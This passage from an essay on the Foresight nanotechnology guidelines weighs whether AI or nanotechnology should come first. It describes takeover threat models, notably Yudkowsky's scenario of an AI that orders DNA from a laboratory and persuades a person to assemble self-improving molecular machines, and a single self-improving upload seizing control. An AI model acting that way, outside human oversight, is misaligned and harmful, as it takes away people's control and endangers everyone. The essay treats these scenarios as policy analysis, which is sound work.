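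Joy's main precedent was the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries, followed by international conventions on biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993. He admitted that checking compliance would be much harder for technologies with large commercial markets. Inspectors would need access to company laboratories on an unprecedented scale, and scientists would have to adopt something like the Hippocratic oath and report colleagues who broke it. In *Promise and Peril*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000) replied that the technologies were inevitable and that ethical guidelines and oversight were better.

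Foresight answered that a perfect ban might work in theory, but a ban that was 99.99 per cent effective would leave the technology to the 0.01 per cent who ignored it. Jacobstein later added that countries had violated the biological weapons treaty on a massive scale from the start, which weakens Joy's best example. He conceded that controls on nuclear weapons had partly worked, but those controls rely on scarce materials, and molecular factories would use carbon, which is abundant.

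The reply assumes that the violators could finish the job alone. A ban would also deprive them of published research, trained staff and suppliers, which matters a great deal if the job is big. In *Molecular Manufacturing*, her testimony to Congress, Peterson (2003) said that a project aimed directly at molecular manufacturing would have to be large, and therefore fairly easy to monitor, and might take 10 to 15 years. If so, a ban would have been easiest to enforce just when she was arguing against one. But better tools were spreading around the world and would eventually make small, secret projects possible, so she thought it safest to start a fast, open project that everyone could watch. This prospect is a good reason to doubt that a ban could last forever, but it doesn't show that a ban couldn't delay the technology by a decade or two.

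Technologies are also easier to slow than both sides supposed. In *Don't Count Society Out*, Brown and Duguid (2001) argued that Joy had overlooked the ways society already restrains technology and relied too much on scientists refusing to do the work. They recalled that in 1974 nuclear experts were predicting some 4,000 power plants in the United States by the end of the century, but the country had only about 100. Genetically modified crops had looked equally unstoppable until they met resistance from European regulators, Indian protesters and wary consumers. One company earned less than $1 million from licensing a modified maize called StarLink, then faced costs of hundreds of millions when it turned up where it was not allowed. These examples show that law and public opinion can hold back a commercial industry, but they are weaker evidence that either could restrain a secret military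 programme.

The 99.99 per cent argument also counts against Foresight's own rules. Anyone willing to defy an international ban would also ignore a voluntary code, and so would some people who would have obeyed a law. If one violator is enough for a catastrophe, the Guidelines fail by the same test as the ban. Foresight's case therefore has to rest on having responsible developers who know the technology well enough to detect and stop the others, which a ban would not provide.

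By 2006 Jacobstein was saying much the same, writing that a sophisticated and determined adversary could get around most guidelines and built-in controls, and that defending against one might require active monitoring and an "immune system" of protective machines. He accepted Joy's objection that such a system could attack what it was supposed to protect, as the body's immune system sometimes does, and proposed several layers of security and constant improvement. The Guidelines therefore depend on an active shield to protect against deliberate misuse, with all the difficulties that Drexler's version had.

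### Zyvex, Congress and the question of audits

The first company to endorse the Guidelines was Zyvex, one of the earliest nanotechnology firms. Its chief executive, Jim Von Ehr, said in the Foresight Institute's press release *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000) that funding agencies, "even military ones", should require a pledge to follow the Guidelines before paying for advanced work. That would have tied the rules to funding, as NIH's were. The endorsement was hardly independent, since two of the company's senior scientists, Merkle and Freitas, had helped to draft the document.

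Foresight's best opportunity to influence policy came on 9 April 2003, when Peterson testified before the House science committee. The staff briefing in the record, *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (House Committee on Science, 2003), cited Joy's essay and *Prey*, Michael Crichton's novel about a swarm of predatory nanorobots. Peterson told the committee that draft safety rules for accidents already existed and that companies could ease public fears by endorsing them early. She considered deliberate abuse the most serious problem. Her examples were the very rapid production of conventional weapons, the surveillance of whole populations with tiny sensors, and new weapons resembling "smart" chemical ones.

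Her most urgent request was for a review in which supporters and critics of molecular manufacturing would present their technical cases to unbiased physicists. She argued that nobody would fund a serious project or a proper study of the technology's consequences until someone settled whether it was feasible.

The House gave her much of what she wanted. The bill, U.S. House of Representatives' *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003), called for a study of whether molecular manufacturing was feasible, what stood in its way and, if it could be done, roughly when. A second study would consider the need for safety standards on seven topics:

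- self-replicating machines
- the release of such machines into nature
- the distribution of molecular manufacturing development
- encryption
- defensive technologies
- the use of nanotechnology to extend the human brain
- the use of nanotechnology in developing AI

According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, the bill's drafters used the Foresight Guidelines when they worded this part. The House passed the bill 405 to 19.

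The final law, dated 3 December 2003, replaced the study of whether molecular manufacturing is feasible with a less ambitious one of "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules join up without a machine to position them. In comments that Rawstern (2003) collected for the website Nanotechnology Now, Phoenix complained that the change deliberately excluded the technology he cared about. Reynolds pointed out that researchers had already demonstrated self-assembling devices, and compared the study to an inquiry into whether integrated circuits are possible.

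The U.S. Congress' *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003) kept the safety study with six of its seven topics, including AI. Freitas and Merkle were mistaken when they wrote that the law called for only the self-assembly study. The Act dropped the topic of the distribution of molecular manufacturing development, which is the subject of Foresight's rule that only developers who accept the Guidelines should have access to the technology. Congress also told the national nanotechnology programme to consider the possible development of AI "which exceeds human capacity".

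Both studies went to the National Research Council, which published a cautious assessment of feasibility in 2006. The council's workshop on responsible development, recorded in *A Matter of Size* (2006), opened with talks on the toxicity of nanoparticles, the protection of workers and the lack of agreed names for new materials. Regulators had good reason to start there, because people were already breathing in nanoparticles at work and nobody had built a replicator. But Foresight had written most of its rules for other dangers.

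Jacobstein acknowledged in 2006 that open discussion of long-term risks and possible regulation had made the Guidelines hard for people to accept. A company selling coatings or sensors had little to gain from signing a document about runaway replicators, and doing so might have alarmed its customers.

Jacobstein's history of the Guidelines lists workshops, reviewers, conference talks and a presentation for a Senate subcommittee, but no completed scorecard and no audit of any developer. He mentions laboratory certification and random inspections only as possible ways to enforce a future version. An auditor could not have inspected replicators, since none existed, but the scorecards also covered the safe handling of nanoparticles, where there would have been plenty to check.

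Foresight later put some of its effort into formal technical standards, through the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). This work was slow too. In *Foresight's Standards for Molecular Nanosystems*, Forrest reported that ISO had still not ratified a definition of "nanotechnology" after three years of meetings.

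## How to judge whether AI or nanotechnology should come first

Shields and safety rules take time to prepare, so it matters which dangerous technology arrives first and how long people have before the next. Foresight's members had discussed the order of AI and nanotechnology since their first conference in 1989. Most of those who wrote about it wanted AI to come first.

### An engineer's year in ten seconds

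In chapter 5 of *Engines of Creation*, Drexler expected automated engineering and assemblers to keep speeding each other up. The first assemblers would have too many parts for anyone to design by hand. Those assemblers would build faster computers, and the better AI running on them would design better assemblers.

One of Drexler's examples is a machine wired like a human brain but built from assembler-made electronics. Nerve signals travel at no more than about 100 metres per second, and Drexler estimated that the electronic version would think at least a million times faster. With 15 megawatts of power and enough cooling, it would do as much design work in ten seconds as an engineer working eight hours a day for a year.

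The arithmetic is right. Eight hours a day for 365 days comes to 10.5 million seconds, and a millionth of that is 10.5 seconds. The power is plausible too, since 15 megawatts divided by a million is 15 watts, a little less than a human brain uses. Each engineer-year would take about 44 kilowatt-hours of electricity, which an average American home uses in a day and a half.

But engineers also have to build and test things. Suppose experiments take 1 per cent of the year, or about 29 hours, and nobody can speed them up. The machine finishes its thinking in ten seconds and then waits 29 hours for the results, so it is about a hundred times faster than the engineer, not a million times.

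Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If a fraction *f* of the work cannot be sped up and the rest is done *s* times faster, the overall gain is 1/(*f* + (1 − *f*)/*s*). With *f* at 0.01 and *s* at a million, the gain is 99.99. To get half of the millionfold gain, the engineer could spend only about 30 seconds of the year on experiments. If experiments take half the year, the gain is twofold.

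Drexler answered that experiments on molecules can be very fast because tiny parts move only tiny distances. This is a good answer once assemblers exist. Until then, people have to run the experiments with ordinary laboratory equipment, and just making a new protein and checking its shape can take days. The millionfold figure therefore applies to progress after the first assembler, and we can infer little from it about how quickly AI could produce one.

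Drexler did not recommend whether AI or nanotechnology should come first. He cared mainly that defences come before weapons. His plan needed automated engineering to design the active shields, which might seem to favour developing AI first, but he also counted advanced AI among the four dangers.

### The case for AI first

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) argued in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* that the useful questions are whether AI would help people deal with nanotechnology and whether nanotechnology would help them deal with AI. He thought it was a mistake to ask which technology is more dangerous, since people will have to face both.

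He answered yes to the first, provided the AI is "Friendly", meaning its goals are good for people. He answered no to the second, and thought nanotechnology might even make things worse. Enormous computers could let people build a powerful AI by crude methods they barely understood, but would not help them make it Friendly. He also doubted that shields would arrive in time without AI. Guns came centuries before bulletproof vests, and there is still no shield against a nuclear explosion.

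The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already reached the same conclusion. He presented an early version of his paper *Existential Risks* at a Foresight gathering in Palo Alto in April 2001. The paper, published in 2002, introduced the term "differential technological development" for slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Like Foresight, Bostrom did not expect a ban on nanotechnology to hold, but he thought people could influence how fast each technology develops, and perhaps which comes first.

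Bostrom wanted superintelligence first, by which he meant an intellect far better than the best human minds in practically every field. One of his reasons was that it would speed up nanotechnology and so shorten the period he feared most, between the first dangerous replicators and a working defence. Without a superintelligence, he thought, assemblers might be about to spread before any defence was ready, and responsible countries might then have to force the others to accept controls, by pre-emptive attack if necessary.

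He allowed one possible exception. Nanotechnology would make it much easier to scan a brain and run a copy of the mind on a computer (uploading). Anyone who thinks uploads would be a safer route to superintelligence than artificial minds might want nanotechnology first. It isn't obvious that uploads would be safer, though, and *Existential Risks* lists among its risks a takeover by a single upload that keeps making itself smarter.

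Bostrom (2003) made a simpler version of the argument in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. If superintelligence is possible, people will probably have to face its risks sooner or later. If they face them first and survive, they may avoid the risk from nanotechnology. If nanotechnology comes first, they have to survive both. He concluded that the safest course was to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". But "as soon as possible" does not follow, because the argument requires only that AI come before nanotechnology, which it could do even if it arrived in 2100.

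Opponents of powerful technologies say that developing them is like giving loaded guns to children. In the Foresight Institute's *Nanotech and AI* (2009), J. Storrs Hall, then the institute's president, saw some truth in this, because politics had turned nuclear power into missiles on hair-trigger alert and could just as easily produce a world with nanoweapons and no nanofactories. But he argued that AI, unlike any earlier technology, could give the children an adult.

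Hall added that this would work only "if we build it right", but he did not explain how to do that. Yudkowsky and Bostrom attached the same condition, and the argument depends mostly on it. Bostrom thought that the first superintelligence would quickly develop molecular manufacturing, including weapons that could probably disarm a nuclear power. If that superintelligence were badly built, people would therefore face the dangers of AI and nanotechnology at the same time.

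### What would reverse the answer

Some invented numbers help show what the argument depends on. Suppose AI carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe and nanotechnology a 5 per cent risk, but a safe AI would cut the risk from nanotechnology to 1 per cent. With AI first, the chance of surviving both is 0.90 × 0.99, or 0.891, so the total risk is 10.9 per cent. The table compares this with three other cases.

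| Order | First risk | Second risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, then nanotechnology | 10% | 1% | 10.9% |
| Nanotechnology, then AI | 5% | 10% | 14.5% |
| Nanotechnology, then AI that the delay has made safer | 5% | 4% | 8.8% |
| AI after the same delay, then nanotechnology | 4% | 1% | 5.0% |

Developing AI first is better in the first comparison, but developing nanotechnology first would be better if the delay made AI much safer. On these numbers, the delay would have to reduce the risk from AI to below about 6.2 per cent.

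Delaying AI might make it safer, because researchers could use the extra years to learn how to give AI systems reliable goals, and governments could use them to agree on rules. But developing nanotechnology first would also bring the cheap nanocomputers that worried Yudkowsky. If those raised the risk from AI to 15 per cent, the total risk would be about 19 per cent.

In the last row of the table, AI is delayed just as long and becomes just as safe, but nobody builds assemblers in the meantime, and the total falls to 5 per cent. This row weakens the case for developing nanotechnology first more than any other, because in this example the extra time makes AI safer and nanotechnology contributes nothing. The argument from delay therefore supports slowing AI down, not building nanotechnology first, unless nanotechnology would itself help people to control AI.

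Waiting has its own dangers, which the example leaves out. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished "state risks", which build up for as long as people remain in a dangerous situation, from "step risks", which come with a particular transition. A long wait adds to state risks but gives people time to reduce step risks. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a guide for an online reading group, he judged the state risks of the world before AI to be low compared with the step risk of AI itself, and this was a big reason he thought fast progress in computer hardware was undesirable. He still wanted AI before nanotechnology, but no longer as soon as possible. As a reason against waiting, the guide adds that many people alive today will die during a long wait and that advanced technology might have saved them.

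Yudkowsky went further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), where he and Nate Soares called for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. This is consistent with his earlier argument, because he had only ever wanted *Friendly* AI to come first, and he no longer believed anyone was close to knowing how to build it.

The example also assumes that a safe AI would cut the risk from nanotechnology from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. The order matters only because the first technology can change the risk from the second. Without that reduction, the total risk would be 14.5 per cent whichever technology came first.

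### One superintelligence or many

Bostrom thought that the first superintelligence might have no rivals, in which case it could stop anyone from misusing nanotechnology. In 2017, Peterson and colleagues wrote that they did not want anything to have that much power. They called this outcome a "Benevolent Dictator" scenario at best, and argued that civilisation is already a superintelligence, made up of people, companies and machines that mostly deal with one another voluntarily. They wanted many AI systems with different owners to join it and check one another.

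They agreed with Bostrom that AI was more likely to take off suddenly than gradually, which makes their plan harder to carry out. They replied that anyone able to give the first superintelligence the right goals should also be able to stop it from taking over. They may be right, but that team would still have no control over what other teams build. And if many people have powerful AI, some will want it to design weapons. The 1 per cent in the example would then depend on whether the defenders' systems could keep up with the attackers'.

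Peterson and colleagues did not recommend whether AI or nanotechnology should come first. They thought that the most advanced stage of nanotechnology was still decades away and that the other risks they discussed were more urgent. Because forecasts for AI differed by a factor of ten or more, they looked for precautions that would be useful whether it came early or late. Making the world safe against attacks with nanotechnology would require making it safe against biological attacks, and safety against advanced AI would require safety against cyberattacks. People can therefore start with defenses against biological attacks and cyberattacks without settling which technology should come first.

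Their concern about computer security has held up well. They expected software that could find unknown vulnerabilities by itself to arrive before human-level AI, and thought existing systems would not survive it. Sanders (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 that they had separately found weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet. These flaws are in the mathematics, whereas the 2017 paper mostly discussed operating systems, and US agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat.

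Drexler had meanwhile come to doubt that superintelligence had to be a single agent. He set out this view in a 2018 talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*, and in a long 2019 report with the same main title. He argued that AI comes out of research and development, and that AI systems can take over that work one task at a time. One system might propose designs while others test them or look for faults. Progress could become extremely fast without any machine that rewrites itself or has long-term goals of its own. He called the result "comprehensive AI services".

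This changes the choice between AI and nanotechnology, because people could use the automated engineering that Drexler wanted in 1986 to design defences without first creating something that might replace humanity. In essays published in 2025 and 2026 in his newsletter, *AI Prospects*, Drexler continues to treat intelligence as a resource that people can apply to problems. He suggests that rival powers use it to develop defences and to check that each side is keeping its agreements.

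Customers want agents and companies are selling them, which is the obvious objection to Drexler's proposal, but some of these agents work much as he imagined. In an interview translated in 凤凰网's *山姆奥特曼最新访谈* (2026), Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, described 10,000 agents working on one problem with no leader and no interest in who gets the credit, dropping an idea as soon as a better one appears. Capability on that scale evidently does not require one giant mind. The group as a whole may still be unsafe, and Drexler's proposal still needs people to decide what such systems work on and to check the results.

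### How the forecasts compare with events

In his post, Hall predicted from "futurist's intuition" that real AI was about a decade off and real nanotechnology a decade after that, or roughly 2019 and 2029. He was too early about AI. In 2019 the best language models could write a few plausible paragraphs but could do little else reliably. By December 2026 AI systems were making original discoveries in mathematics, and Altman was saying that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity". Hall's date for nanotechnology is still three years away, but no laboratory has anything close to a molecular factory.

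He was right about the order, although nobody seems to have planned it. AI companies could sell each improvement and use the money to pay for the next, while hardly anyone was funding a direct attempt to build an assembler. Bostrom had written that how far "we" can affect the development of technologies depends on who "we" are. Foresight was a small institute in Palo Alto and could only argue for the order it preferred.

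The length of the gap remains uncertain. In one scenario in Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, it lasts about a week. An AI works out how to design proteins that do particular jobs, emails the DNA sequences to a laboratory that makes them to order, and persuades someone to mix the vials that arrive. The proteins form a crude molecular machine that follows instructions, perhaps sent as sound from a loudspeaker, to build a better machine. This process repeats until it produces full nanotechnology.

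Advances in protein design have made some of this easier. But the week leaves almost no time to recover if anything goes wrong. Each machine has to work well enough to build the next, in conditions where nobody has tested anything like it, and simulations are least reliable where there are no experiments to check them against. An extremely capable AI might need far fewer experiments than people do, but it would still need some, and by Amdahl's law the time they take would limit its overall speed.

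*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, makes a less extreme case. They argue that AI able to speed up research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years, and they include nanotechnology among the destructive technologies that might result. On that view, the gap between such AI and nanotechnology could be a few years. That is much longer than a week, but still little time for governments to agree on inspections or build a shield.

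In an interview on the podcast of the investment firm a16z on 6 December 2026, Altman said that the next generation of models, given huge amounts of computing power and some kind of feedback loop, could invent things that had been out of reach, such as space elevators and nanobots. According to the translation by 凤凰网, he added that the order in which such inventions arrive is hard to predict. He gave no date for nanobots and did not explain how a model would design or build one, so the interview is weak evidence about timing. Sanders reports that Altman also acknowledged that experts disagree about how much AI can speed up biology when experiments are slow and data are limited. Slow experiments and limited data are also a difficulty for developing assemblers.

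Altman's remarks on safety bear more directly on the case for AI first. He called himself a "natural-born tech accelerationist", but said he was not very confident that people would be safe if a company let AI improve itself without limit. He wanted governments to restrict how fast and how far AI could improve itself. Bostrom's 2003 argument depends on great care, and Altman, the head of a leading AI company, did not expect companies to take that care without such limits.

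Foresight now puts much of its effort into AI. It gives grants to researchers and runs workspaces in San Francisco and Berlin, called nodes, for projects on using AI safely and using it for science. The safety projects include work on computer security, privacy and cooperation between AI systems, much as Peterson and colleagues recommended in 2017. The institute also funds work that uses AI to advance molecular nanotechnology.
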